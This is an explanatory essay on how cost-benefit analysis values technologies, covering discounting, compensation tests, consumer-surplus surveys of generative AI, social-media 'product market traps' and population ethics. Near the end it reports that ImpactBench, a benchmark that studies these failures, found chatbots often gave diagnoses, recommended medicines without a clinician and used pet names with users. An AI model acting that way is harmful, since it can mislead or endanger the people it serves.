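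For something people already have, the analyst can instead ask for their *willingness to accept*, the least they would take to give it up. This can differ a lot from their willingness to pay, partly because income limits what people can pay but not what they can demand. Suppose a delivery drone is worth 200 a year to its customers but spoils the quiet of a poor street. The residents could pay at most 50 a year to keep the drone away, but would want 400 a year to put up with it. The drone has a net gain of 150 if the analyst values quiet by willingness to pay, and a net loss of 200 if the analyst uses willingness to accept. By choosing a measure, the analyst is in effect deciding whether the residents have a right to quiet or the firm has a right to fly.

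Buyers often pay less than they were willing to. If three people would pay 9, 7 and 5 for a device that sells for 4, they spend 12 on something worth 21 to them. The difference of 9 is their *consumer surplus*. To find the net social benefit, the analyst adds the producers' surplus, which is what they earn above their costs, and subtracts any harm to other people.

### Discounting

Analysts give less weight to later effects, partly because money that is not spent today can earn a return. The standard formula for the total, or *net present value*, is

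NPV = Σ (Bₜ − Cₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

where Bₜ and Cₜ are the benefits and costs in year t, r is the discount rate, and the sum runs from the present (t = 0) to the last year in which the technology has any effect. At a rate of 3%, a benefit of 100 that arrives in 50 years counts as 100 / 1.03⁵⁰, or about 23.

The choice of rate matters most for technologies whose harms arrive late. Suppose that one brings benefits of 10 a year for 20 years and then, in year 50, does damage of 1,000:

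| Discount rate | Value today of 1 unit in year 50 | Net present value |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.03 | +72 |
| 3.5% | 0.18 | −37 |
| 3% | 0.23 | −79 |
| 2% | 0.37 | −208 |

All four rates have had official backing. The 2003 American guidance used 7% for effects on investment and 3% for effects on consumption, so the technology in the table could pass or fail under the same guidance. The Biden administration replaced both with 2% in 2023, and President Trump then reinstated the older guidance by executive order, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. Cordes, who reviewed a draft of the 2023 version for the government, thought its proposed rate of 1.7% was too precise and was based on years when monetary policy had kept interest rates unusually low. He suggested 3%, with alternatives from 2% to 4% or 5%.

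Britain bases its 3.5% discount rate on assumptions about people instead of market interest rates. It assumes that people discount the future by 1.5% a year simply because it is later. It also assumes that consumption will grow by about 2% a year, and adds another 2% because an extra pound is worth less to someone richer. The 1.5% is controversial because, over 50 years, it alone reduces the weight of a death to less than half, even though the person who dies loses just as much.

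Another proposal is to use lower discount rates for more distant effects, because nobody knows the right rate. If 1% and 7% are equally likely, the analyst can average the two discounted values. The result matches a single rate of about 3.9% for an effect 1 year away, 2.3% at 50 years and 1.4% at 200 years, because the 7% case soon adds almost nothing to the average. Cordes accepts that such schedules have some support but warns that their shape depends heavily on the assumed probabilities.

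### Compensation that nobody has to pay

The final sum subtracts some people's losses from other people's gains, although no instrument can compare one person's happiness with another's. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test to avoid this comparison. A change passes if the winners could fully compensate the losers and still be better off. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* gives Kaldor's example, Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which helped people who bought bread and hurt landowners. Kaldor thought an economist had only to show that compensation was possible, and that whether anyone should pay it was a political question.

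If the tomato harvester earns large growers an extra 50 and costs small growers 30, it passes the compensation test, because the large growers could pay the small growers 30 and keep 20. It still passes if the large growers pay nothing and the small growers go bankrupt.

In 1941 Tibor Scitovsky showed that the test can also contradict itself. *Scitovsky Reversals and Practical Benefit-Cost Analysis* (Just, Schmitz and Zerbe, 2012) discusses a small example by the legal philosopher Jules Coleman. Two people consume two goods, here wheat and cotton, and both would rather have one unit of each than two units of either.

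| | Before the project | After the project |
|---|---|---|
| Mr. 1 | 2 wheat | 1 wheat |
| Ms. 2 | 1 cotton | 2 cotton |

After the project, Ms. 2 could give Mr. 1 a unit of cotton. He would then have one of each, which he prefers to his original two units of wheat, and she would have what she started with, so the project passes. But suppose the project has gone ahead and someone proposes to undo it. If it were undone, Mr. 1 could give Ms. 2 a unit of wheat. She would then have one of each, which she prefers to two units of cotton, and he would be no worse off than under the project, so undoing it passes too.

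Scitovsky's remedy was to approve a change only if it passes the test and its reversal fails. Coleman's project would fail that stricter test, and so would a proposal to undo it. Adding up money values does not avoid the problem. In 1974 Robin Boadway showed that the sum of everyone's gains and losses in money can be positive both for a change and for its reversal if relative prices differ between the two situations.

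Just and colleagues argue that reversals hardly matter in practice. They prove that if what society can produce stays the same, a reversal requires an *inferior* good, one that people buy less of as they get richer. If what society can produce changes, a reversal requires that it can make more of one good and less of another. They say new technologies usually let society make at least as much of everything. Reversals also disappear if the winners actually compensate the losers. This is a good defence of the test for a better loom, but it is less convincing for a technology that supplies more of one good by using up another that nobody can replace, as CFCs did with the ozone layer.

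A more common complaint is that the test treats a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. Distributional weights are meant to correct this. A simple version multiplies each person's gain or loss by average income divided by that person's own income. Suppose average income is $60,000, and a device brings a gain of $100 to someone who earns $180,000 and a loss of $20 to someone who earns $20,000. Without weights, the total is +$80. With them, the gain counts as $33 and the loss as $60, so the total is −$27.

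The 2023 American draft encouraged agencies to consider such weights. Cordes objected that a weighted total mixes efficiency and fairness in one number, so readers cannot tell which of them determined the result. The weights also assume that an extra dollar is worth less to a richer person, and he thought there was little evidence for this, especially in comparisons between different people. He wanted agencies to publish the unweighted total and show separately who gains and who loses. This is sensible advice about presentation, but an unweighted total gives every dollar a weight of one, and that choice also needs a justification. The objection about evidence also applies to the British discount rate. More than half of that rate comes from assuming that an extra pound will be worth less to people in the future because they will be richer. Over 50 years or more, many of those people will not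 be the ones alive now, so this too is partly a comparison between different people.

### What innovators keep

Officials could avoid much of this work if profit were a reliable sign of social value. *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (Nordhaus, 2004) estimates how much of the benefit from new technology reaches innovators as profit beyond a normal return on their investment. Suppose an invention cuts the cost of a product from 100 to 90. Competitors can still use the old method, so the inventor cannot charge more than 100. If the inventor keeps a share α of the saving, the price becomes 90 + 10α. With α at 7%, the price is 90.70, so customers gain 9.30 and the inventor gains 0.70. As patents expire and rivals imitate the invention, the inventor's share shrinks at an annual rate λ.

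If productivity grows steadily at a rate h, innovators' extra profit margin in the model settles at αh / (λ − h). Faster growth should therefore raise margins, and α can be estimated from the size of the rise. Nordhaus looked for this link in data on American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. His eight estimates of α ranged from about 6% to 10%, and he took 7% as his central figure. He could not estimate λ from the same data, so he assumed 20% a year, which fits the rate at which firms let patents lapse.

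He assumed economic growth of 3% and a discount rate of 10% to compare the whole stream of benefits with the innovators' part of it. He concluded that innovators keep about 2.2% of the total, and his other estimates ranged from 1.3% to 3.3%. A rough calculation shows why the figure is so low. If the benefits last forever while the innovator's part shrinks by 20% a year, the innovator keeps α × (0.10 − 0.03) / (0.10 − 0.03 + 0.20), which is about a quarter of α, or 1.8%.

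The estimate of the innovators' share is low because its definition of profit leaves out the normal return that innovators also receive. Nordhaus notes that American inventions also raised productivity abroad, which makes his estimate too high, and that foreign inventions raised American productivity without adding to American profits, which makes it too low. The estimate is also an average, and the share varies a great deal between industries. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary of the study, contrasts drug companies, which may keep a large part of what their products are worth, with weather forecasting, where new knowledge is public and nobody can keep much of its value.

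Private profit is therefore a poor guide to social value. A firm that keeps 2% of a $1,000 benefit earns the same $20 as a firm that keeps 20% of a $100 benefit. A third firm could earn $20 from a product that does $500 of damage to people who never bought it. Nordhaus's figures also omit such damage, because he measures social benefit by productivity, and chemical companies' productivity did not fall when their products thinned the ozone layer.

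Investors can make the opposite mistake and take social value as a sign of future profit. Nordhaus calculated that if internet-era firms could have kept 90% of the gains from their faster productivity growth, their market value would have risen by about $5.8 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they could have kept only 7%, it would have risen by about $410 billion.

### What generative AI is worth to its users

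Consumer surplus is also largely missing from gross domestic product (GDP), which values goods at the prices people pay. If the device that cost 4 became free, its three buyers would gain a total of 12, while measured spending would fall by 12. Some economists have proposed a supplementary measure, GDP-B (the "B" stands for benefits), that includes consumer surplus. Collis reports in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* that counting Facebook alone adds 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth on this measure between 2004 and 2017.

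Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, applied the approach to chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They asked American users whether they would give up all such tools for one month, starting the next morning, for a sum of money. Each person saw one sum, chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, and answered yes or no. They asked about willingness to accept because the respondents already had the tools. Anyone who gave up a paid tool would also save the subscription fee, so the answers should already account for that fee.

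The team recruited its samples on Prolific, an online survey platform, and matched them to the American population by age, gender and ethnicity. It excluded people who had never used generative AI. This left 1,491 usable responses from July 2025 and 1,908 from March 2026.

To turn yes-or-no answers into a range of values, the team fitted a *logit* model, an S-shaped curve that relates the size of an offer to the probability that a user accepts it:

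Pr(accept p) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + β ln p))

Here p is the offer, α sets the position of the curve (and is unrelated to Nordhaus's α), and the slope β determines how quickly acceptance rises with the offer. The median value is the offer that half of users would accept. The mean is the area under the curve of refusals, which the team cut off at $500 because it had made no higher offer. Multiplying the mean by the number of users and by twelve months gives the yearly total.

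| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per month | $3.39 or $2.27 | about $11.40 |
| Adult users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

Higher valuations alone, with the number of users unchanged, would account for about $31 billion of the $56 billion increase. New users alone, at the old valuation, would account for about $20 billion. The remaining $5 billion comes from the two changes combined. Brynjolfsson and colleagues give two figures for the 2025 median without explaining the difference, so the median rose either fivefold or more than threefold. This doesn't affect the totals, which depend on the mean.

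The mean is about eleven times the median, so a minority of users accounts for most of the total. In March 2026, 12% of those offered $500 refused it. The calculation values their access at exactly $500, so they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 mean.

The mean depends heavily on the cut-off. The researchers do not give the slope of the basic curve, but it can be inferred from their figures. The share of users who refuse an offer p is 1 / (1 + (p/m)^β), where m is the median and β is the slope. A median of about $11.40 and a mean of $124.50 with a cut-off of $500 fit this formula only if β is about 0.4. Whenever β is below 1, the mean without a cut-off is infinite. With a slope of 0.4, doubling an offer reduces the share who refuse by at most about a quarter, but the next range of offers is twice as wide. Each doubling of the cut-off therefore adds at least about one and a half times as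 much to the mean as the one before.

With a cut-off of $1,000, the same curve and survey answers give a mean of about $200 and a total of a little over $275 billion. These figures may be too high, because the curve predicts that 17% or 18% of users would refuse $500, but only 12% did. If 12% refused every offer from $500 to $1,000, the total would be about $255 billion. The researchers call their cut-off conservative, which is true if the refusals were sincere. But nobody had to give up a chatbot, and some people may refuse any offer in a survey.

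### How far to trust the figure

Answers to hypothetical questions can also be too low. Collis reports that people valued Facebook 3.5 times as highly when their choice could have real consequences as when it was hypothetical. Nobody has shown that the same is true of chatbots.

Payment data suggest that the survey may have reached unusually keen users. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) examined card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that 2.9% were paying for a major AI service in April 2026, nearly all of them $30 a month or less. In the March survey, 25.5% of users said they had a paid subscription, which would be about 14% of all adults if 56% of adults use generative AI, as the researchers assume. The survey included subscriptions that employers pay for, which explains part of the gap. Many people get what they need from free versions,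 so low spending does not by itself show that the tools are worth little. Egan and colleagues expect strong competition to leave consumers with much of the surplus, which fits Nordhaus's findings.

A different method supports the growth in value, though not its level. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) used votes from LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, to estimate that surplus per user rose by 38% to 54% between July 2024 and July 2025. Votes only show which answer people prefer, so Caoui had to start from the $98 survey mean to express the gain in dollars.

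Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an earlier estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson of $97 billion for 2024, based on the same $98 and 82.3 million users. The 2025 figure of $116 billion is higher only because the number of users is larger.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* reports a yearly surplus of $183 billion in the third wave of the survey, in July 2026. The average value per user had fallen slightly since March, and the growth in the surplus came from new users. The rapid rise in valuations between the first two waves had therefore stopped, at least for a few months.

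Even an accurate figure would be only one part of a cost-benefit analysis. Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out producers' gains and effects on other people, and they mention addiction and the loss of expertise as possible harms. Willingness to accept also measures how much people want to keep something, which may differ from how much good it does them. Parfit's addict, who has a free lifetime supply of the drug, would demand a lot of money to go without it for a month, so the method would produce a large surplus estimate. Similarly, people in one study wanted substantial payment to leave Facebook for a month, then reported feeling slightly better without it.

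### Valuing a technology that nobody has used

Before a technology launches, people can only guess what they would pay for it, because they have never tried it. Early users' valuations may not be much more reliable. In December 2024, Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed a smaller sample of 502 people and found that the median value of chatbots was $0.52 a month. Fifteen months later the median was about $11, more than twenty times as high. The tools had improved, people had found more uses for them, and millions of new users had joined. An analyst who had projected the first figure forward would have greatly underestimated how much the typical user would value chatbots.

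The size of this rise is uncertain. Collis's slides describe a survey of 2,000 people, also from the end of 2024, in which 50.6% of users preferred to keep the tools when offered $3. That implies a median of about $3, six times the figure from the smaller sample. If the larger survey is right, the median rose nearly fourfold over the period, which would still have made an early valuation badly out of date.

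Analysts can also try to forecast demand. If a breakthrough lowers the price of an existing product, consumers gain roughly the fall in price multiplied by the average of the old and new quantities. For example, if the price falls from 10 to 6 and sales rise from 100 to 140, consumers gain about 4 × 120, or 480. If sales rise to 300 instead, they gain about 800. A completely new product has no old price or quantity, so the analyst has to guess the whole demand curve, up to the price at which nobody would buy.

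*The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (Florio, Bastianin and Castelnovo, 2018) shows how uncertain forecasts of demand are, even for an established industry. The paper fits S-shaped growth curves to the number of accelerators in the world since 1968. The market would be 95% full by 2046 if the machines that existed in 2014 met 60% of eventual demand, and by 2032 if they met 90%. The 60% curve fitted the past best, but the curves rely on an assumed final market size, which a breakthrough could change.

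Analysts usually handle such uncertainty by replacing each single forecast with a range of possible values and their probabilities. A computer then repeatedly draws a value for every item and calculates the net present value. The results form a probability distribution showing how likely the project is to lose money for society as a whole. The simulation covers only the effects the analyst has listed. An analyst in 1930 could have assigned probabilities to the price of Freon and the number of poisonings it would prevent, but the simulation would still have left out damage to the ozone layer. It would also have left out option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open, unless the analyst had added it separately.

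The method gives better answers when a project's benefits resemble those of earlier projects. Florio, Bastianin and Castelnovo report that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, had a positive expected net present value. About a third of its measured benefits came from better careers for the students and researchers who trained there, and another third from technology that spread to its suppliers and other firms. Analysts could estimate both without knowing what the physicists would discover.

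## How the choice of measure can reverse the verdict

The total in a cost-benefit analysis depends on what the analysts decide to count as a benefit, and for some technologies a different choice would turn approval into rejection. Much of the method's appeal to governments is that two analysts who use the same figures get the same total. An official who approves a particle accelerator because the total is positive therefore seems to have kept personal opinion out of the decision, even though someone had to choose which benefits to count.

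### Two senses of "objective"

People call a measurement objective when it does not depend on who makes it, or when no value judgement went into it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*, a local and a visitor from Mexico may disagree about whether a day in the north of England was hot, but both will accept that it was 21°C. A measure can easily be objective in the first sense but not the second. Any statistician who follows the rules for a consumer price index will get the same inflation rate, but the rules assume that consumers are better off with the basket of goods they prefer. Similarly, national income includes child care that families pay for but not the care they give their own children, so a country looks richer when more families pay for child care.

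Even so, a measure is useful if people agree on its reading. The Nixon administration tied social security payments to the price index so that increases would no longer depend on political bargaining. The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to such procedures mostly when their own position is weak, because an official whose judgement the public trusts does not need a formula to defend it. A formula makes it harder to favour a friend's project, although somebody still has to choose the formula.

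The philosopher Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, thinks no measure of benefit can be free of value judgements. She calls a claim such as "long commutes are associated with lower well-being" *mixed*, because evidence can confirm or refute it only after someone has decided what well-being is. Psychologists measure it as a balance of good over bad emotions, satisfaction with one's life, or functioning well. Each choice rules out some findings in advance. A researcher who relies on life-satisfaction questionnaires can never find that someone who complains constantly is doing well, and one who measures emotions can never find that a tormented artist is doing well.

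Ernest Nagel, an American philosopher of science, suggested a way round this in 1961. Under his approach, scientists would say only that *if* well-being is life satisfaction, then commuting lowers it. Alexandrova replies that someone must still choose which of these conditional claims to study. Researchers could borrow their community's idea of well-being, but its members disagree. They could study every idea of well-being, but these include knowledge of God and a meditative state, and nobody can measure them all. They could leave the choice to philosophers or voters, but researchers face such judgements throughout their work, for instance when deciding which kinds of parental involvement are healthy. Scientists may also be well placed to make these judgements. Developmental psychologists came to think attachment crucial to a child's well-being partly because they knew how institutions harmed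 orphans.

Nagel was right that a conditional claim can be plainly true or false, but a ministry cannot act on one without also accepting its condition. Measuring benefit, as opposed to hours or kilograms, requires a view of what is good for people. So no measure of benefit is value-free, although everyone who uses it may get the same reading. Alexandrova's practical worry is that researchers will impose a view of well-being on people who have good reason to reject it, or will not notice that they hold one. She reports that a British Treasury economist told a civil servant, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

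### Paying to get rid of an app one uses

The survey that valued chatbots asked people how much money they would accept to give up chatbots. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) shows that users can demand a large sum to give up a product even when many of them would pay to abolish it.

Their explanation needs only two quantities. Let u(1, X) be how well off a person is when using a platform that a share X of other people also use, and u(0, X) how well off the same person is without it while those others carry on. Both are measured against a world where nobody uses it, so u(0, 0) = 0. If the platform is free, then

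value of one's own access = u(1, X) − u(0, X)

value of the platform's existence = u(1, X)

The two values differ when other people's use affects non-users. Economists usually assume it doesn't, which makes u(0, X) zero and the two values equal. But suppose, with invented figures, that u is −10 for a student who uses the platform and would be −40 if she were the only one of her friends without it. She would demand 30 to quit but pay up to 10 for the platform to disappear. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a *product market trap*. People can be in one even if they understand their situation perfectly and have no trouble with self-control.

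To look for such traps, the team recruited American college students through College Pulse, a survey company, in the summer of 2023. Students first practised on a hypothetical offer to give up Uber. The researchers then asked TikTok and Instagram users for the minimum payment they would accept to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else at their university stayed on. Yes-or-no questions narrowed each student's minimum to a range of $20. One student per university would receive a real offer, drawn by a computer. If the student's stated minimum was below the offer, they would be invited to deactivate their account for the full amount. If it was above the offer, they would get nothing, so students who exaggerated risked losing a payment they would have accepted.

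Next, students considered a shutdown across their university, which the team would carry out if it recruited more than two-thirds of the students there. In one version, the researchers would offer money to every participating student, and each said how much they would want to quit, given that the others had been asked too. In the other, one randomly chosen student would decide for all the participants. The researchers would pay the rest just enough to make up for their loss, so the chosen student did not have to worry about them. That student first chose between a shutdown and no shutdown, with no payment for either choice. Anyone who picked the shutdown then said whether they would still want it if they could get up to $200 for leaving things as they were. If the chosen student returned to the app early, the shutdown would end for everyone and that student would get no payment.

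The averages below come from Bursztyn and colleagues' 2024 draft. A negative figure is the amount students would give up to have the platform switched off.

| Value of four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| To users, if they quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| To users, if the others are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| To users, if all participants quit | −$24 | −$6 |
| To non-users, if all participants quit | −$65 | −$39 |

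TikTok was worth $55 a month to its average user by the usual measure, but did that user $24 of harm by the other. The gap implies that being the only one without TikTok would cost about $79. Non-users put the harm to themselves at $65, which is reasonably close given that they are different people and answered a simpler question.

The $39 is more surprising, because it means the average user would have wanted to be paid to leave even if the others were asked to leave too. Many students would therefore have liked everyone to quit but would also have liked to be the exception, so they would tend to break an agreement to quit together. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that some people enjoy being among the few with access.

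A vote among Instagram users would have kept the platform, even though their valuations summed to a negative amount. Only 46% preferred the shutdown, and the median user valued Instagram's existence at +$10, but the average was negative because those who disliked it felt more strongly. The team also asked students whether they would rather live in a world without each platform. Among users, 33% said yes for TikTok and 57% for Instagram, although TikTok had come out worse when money was involved. Perhaps some people want a month's rest from TikTok but don't want to lose it permanently.

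### How far the student figures can be trusted

In *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), only 57% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the platforms more. Among Instagram users, 39% of those who refused would have preferred a world without Instagram, compared with 57% of those who agreed. Nearly three-quarters of the users in the final sample were women, and only 25 students in it did not use Instagram. The paper combines users and non-users into an average of −$43 for TikTok. Almost half of the people in that average were non-users, compared with about a third of those who began the survey. With the original proportions, the average would be about −$38.

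No shutdown took place, because the researchers did not reach two-thirds of the students anywhere. They admit that their wording may have come close to deception. Students in the Instagram and maps surveys put the chance of reaching the target at about 45% on average, so many of them took the possibility seriously. Those who thought it more likely disliked the platforms at least as much as the others did.

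The two scales also had different lower limits. Anyone can quit alone for free, so the team could not record a value far below zero for that choice, whereas the value of a shutdown could go down to about −$200. Even when the researchers assumed that everyone who wanted no money to quit alone valued their account at −$210, the averages were $38 for TikTok and $19 for Instagram. They also ran the experiment with navigation apps such as Google Maps. The average user valued the existence of those apps positively, and only 5% of respondents wanted a world without them, so the wording alone is very unlikely to have produced the negative results.

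The evidence for the reversal is stronger than the evidence for its explanation. Among users who wished the platform did not exist, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok said they stayed for fear of missing out. A third of the TikTok group mentioned addiction. But when the researchers asked this group how they would feel if they alone quit, 35% spoke of missing out, 33% said they would not mind, and 17% expected to benefit. The harm of being a non-user cannot fully explain why people stay if they expect no such harm.

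The two valuations of TikTok are compatible because they use different baselines, and the right one to use depends on the decision. The $55 is relevant to a student deciding whether to quit, since other people's use would stay the same. The −$24 is a better guide for a university considering a ban, because a ban would change other people's use too.

### What people demand and how they feel

A disagreement between what people pay and how they feel is harder to remove. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) measured both in a randomised experiment that had people deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The median participant had valued access at $100, about three times the median for TikTok or Instagram among the students. Those who deactivated Facebook spent more time with friends and family and more time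 watching television alone. They knew less about the news, held less polarised political views and reported greater well-being. After the four weeks, they used Facebook less and valued it less.

Allcott and colleagues drew different conclusions from their experiment in two versions of their abstract. In the published version, they write that the fall in valuations suggests traditional metrics may overstate consumer surplus. In another, they conclude that any such bias is probably small compared with the large surplus Facebook generates. Both can be true, since a bias can be real and small, but a minister who read only the first would get a different impression of Facebook from one who read only the second.

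A much larger experiment shows how small the change in mood is. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 presidential election. All had agreed to stop using the platform for $25 a week. A randomly chosen 27% stayed off for six weeks and the rest for one. Afterwards, everyone reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The longer break improved an index of these answers by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. The Instagram result was no longer statistically significant after the team adjusted for the number of outcomes it had tested. Psychological treatments improve emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations on average. People spent most of the time they saved on Facebook, and all of the time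 they saved on Instagram, on other phone apps.

Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that traps reconcile high valuations with harm to well-being, but that does not quite explain these two experiments. Participants left while most of their friends stayed, which is when missing out should hurt most, and yet they felt slightly better. Either they had misjudged how they would feel, or they wanted Facebook for something other than its effect on their mood, such as keeping up with the news. Which measure to use depends on which theory of well-being is right, and more data on Facebook would not settle that. A hedonist would go by the mood index, while a desire theorist would go by the payments, at least if people still wanted them after learning what life without Facebook was like. Most objective list theorists would subtract something for the lost knowledge.

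### Total and average well-being

Some technologies change how many people there are. Suppose a new crop lets a valley support 5,000 people instead of 1,000, but the work is harder and the diet worse. Average well-being falls by 40%, from 10 to 6, on an invented scale where a life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Total well-being triples, from 10,000 to 30,000.

The objection to using the total is what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. If the valley could hold 200,000 people at 0.1 each, the total would be 20,000, twice the total for the original thousand people with excellent lives. Hardly anyone thinks this would be an improvement. But using the average has implications at least as strange. If 1,000 people live at 10 and another 1,000 could join them at 8 without harming anyone, the average falls, even though every life is good. If everyone lives in torment at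 −10, adding people at −9 raises the average.

One could instead count only the people who would have existed without the crop. The original thousand then lose 4 units each, and the lives of the other four thousand don't count. This seems to dismiss them too quickly, especially since the measure would ignore their lives even if they were miserable. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no way of ranking populations can satisfy every condition on a short list of very plausible ones, so any choice of measure here will have some unwelcome result.

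For most devices, the choice between total and average makes no difference. A better refrigerator, for example, hardly changes the number of people, so the total and the average rise or fall together. The choice matters for farming, contraception and some medicine, which can change the size of the population. People who use official statistics can make this choice without noticing, because national income is a total and income per head is an average.

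### The generations who live through the change

The adoption of farming is probably the closest real case to the valley. Estimates are rough, but the world may have had about five million people when farming began and a couple of hundred million by two thousand years ago. Many early farmers seem to have lived worse than the foragers before them. In *Paleopathology at the Origins of Agriculture* (1984), Mark Cohen and George Armelagos collected studies of skeletons from around the world, and in most regions the farmers' bones had more signs of infection and poor nutrition than the foragers'. Stephanie Marciniak and colleagues reported in 2022 that early European farmers were about four centimetres shorter than expected from their genes. The American writer Jared Diamond had already called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race".

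This evidence is open to dispute. James Wood and colleagues pointed out in 1992 that disease takes time to mark a bone, so a person who dies within days of an infection leaves an unmarked skeleton, while one who survives for years may leave a marked one. More marks among farmers could therefore mean that more of them survived their illnesses. People also took up farming gradually and in very different places, so a single verdict on "early farmers" may be too simple.

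Britain's industrial revolution left better records, but historians still disagree about how much it raised workers' living standards. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated in 1983 that workers' real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein calculated in 1998 that the living standards of the average working-class family rose by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Neither estimate accounts for how long people lived. Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney found that life expectancy in the largest provincial cities was below 30 in the 1830s, compared with around 40 for the whole country. A family that moved to Manchester for better wages could therefore be better off by income but much worse off by life expectancy.

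The baseline is also uncertain. T. S. Ashton, a historian who took a favourable view of the period, argued that without industry Britain's growing population might have suffered as Ireland's did in the famine of the 1840s. If so, the comparison with rural life in 1780 makes factories look worse than they were.

Few people doubt that later generations gained. Whether that makes the change good depends on how their gains are weighed against the losses of people who died first. Suppose a technology causes a loss of 1 unit a year for a century and then brings a gain of 5 units a year forever. With no discounting, the gains are infinitely larger. At a discount rate of 3%, the losses have a present value of 32 units and the gains only 9, so the losses outweigh the gains. The verdict changes at a rate of about 1.8%, close to rates that governments have used. The Kaldor-Hicks test does not help much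 either, because later generations cannot compensate people who have already died, except in the limited sense that the earlier generation might have borrowed more or left less behind.

### When a measure becomes a target

A measure that tracks benefit well may stop doing so once people try to raise it. This is known as Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed in 1975 that statistical relationships in monetary policy tended to break down when the authorities relied on them for control. The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

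An indicator usually has several causes, and only some of them involve the benefit it stands for. Its link with the benefit may be stable while nobody is trying to change the indicator, but a firm that gains from a better score will look for the cheapest way to get one, which may not help anyone. Volkswagen, for example, programmed its diesel cars to recognise regulators' laboratory emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. American regulators reported in 2015 that the cars emitted up to forty times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road.

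The TikTok figures show how a measure of consumer benefit could go wrong in the same way. If the average user is at −24 with the app and −79 as the only person without it, the app scores 55. If the company then adds a feature that makes non-users feel more excluded, lowering the −79 to −99 and changing nothing for users, the score rises to 75 even though no one is better off and non-users are worse off. Bursztyn and colleagues note that producers have an incentive to do this, and suggest that Apple's green bubbles may be an example. On an iPhone, messages from Android phones appear in green instead of blue, so it is obvious who doesn't own an iPhone.

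Not every target fails like this. Deaths from leaking refrigerators, for example, would have been hard to reduce on paper without making the refrigerators safer. Measures of final outcomes are generally harder to game than indirect signs of them, but they take longer to collect. An official who has to judge a technology before launch will have to rely mostly on indirect signs.

### Several measures at once

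If any single measure leaves something out, an obvious remedy is to report several. ImpactBench, a set of tests for AI chatbots, attempts this. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab and several other universities built it and launched it in October 2026, according to *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026). MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* explains that the tests cover 460 kinds of behaviour that a chatbot should show and 349 that it should avoid. For each behaviour, an AI model puts the chatbot under pressure in six conversations, playing a teenager in three and an adult in three. Another AI model then decides whether the behaviour occurred. Ten chatbots went through 48,540 conversations in all.

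The team reports benefits and harms separately, which reveals differences that a single score would hide. The chatbots showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of tests but avoided the undesired behaviour in only 53.1%. On physical health, the figures were 72.9% and 34.9%, the second being low largely because the chatbots offered diagnoses and recommended medicines without a clinician. The ten chatbots' scores spanned about 16 points on benefits and nearly 39 on harms, so a buyer who looked only at benefits would miss most of the difference between them.

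The separate scores still depend on value judgements, because someone had to decide which behaviours are good. For example, calling the user by a pet name counts as a harm, but a lonely user might enjoy it, and a hedonist would want to know whether it harmed them later. The experts who checked the tests also didn't all interpret them the same way. Agreement among outside experts ranged from 0.12 to 0.54 depending on the behaviour, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The team also warns that the tests measure what chatbots do in simulated conversations, which may differ from what happens to the people who use them.

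ImpactBench does not combine its scores into one ranking, and leaves readers to decide what matters to them. But a school that can buy only one chatbot has to combine the scores somehow. Suppose chatbot A scores 80 on benefits and 40 on avoiding harm, while chatbot B scores 65 and 70. With equal weights, B wins by 67.5 to 60. If benefits get more than two-thirds of the weight, A wins. Publishing the weights is better than keeping them in someone's head because other people can object to them, but it does not show that the weights are right. Weights can also have implications that the people who chose them never intended. The economist Martin Ravallion showed in 2012 that the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, implicitly put a far lower money value on an extra year of life in poor countries than in rich ones.

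A more cautious approach is to accept a verdict only if it holds on every reasonable measure. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen has long defended rankings that leave some pairs of options unranked when reasonable measures disagree, and one of Alexandrova's rules for research on well-being is to check whether a result holds despite disagreement about values. Navigation apps clearly pass this test, since their users would want money to give them up, place a positive value on their existence and do not wish them gone. The test gives no verdict on TikTok or early farming, because the measures conflict.

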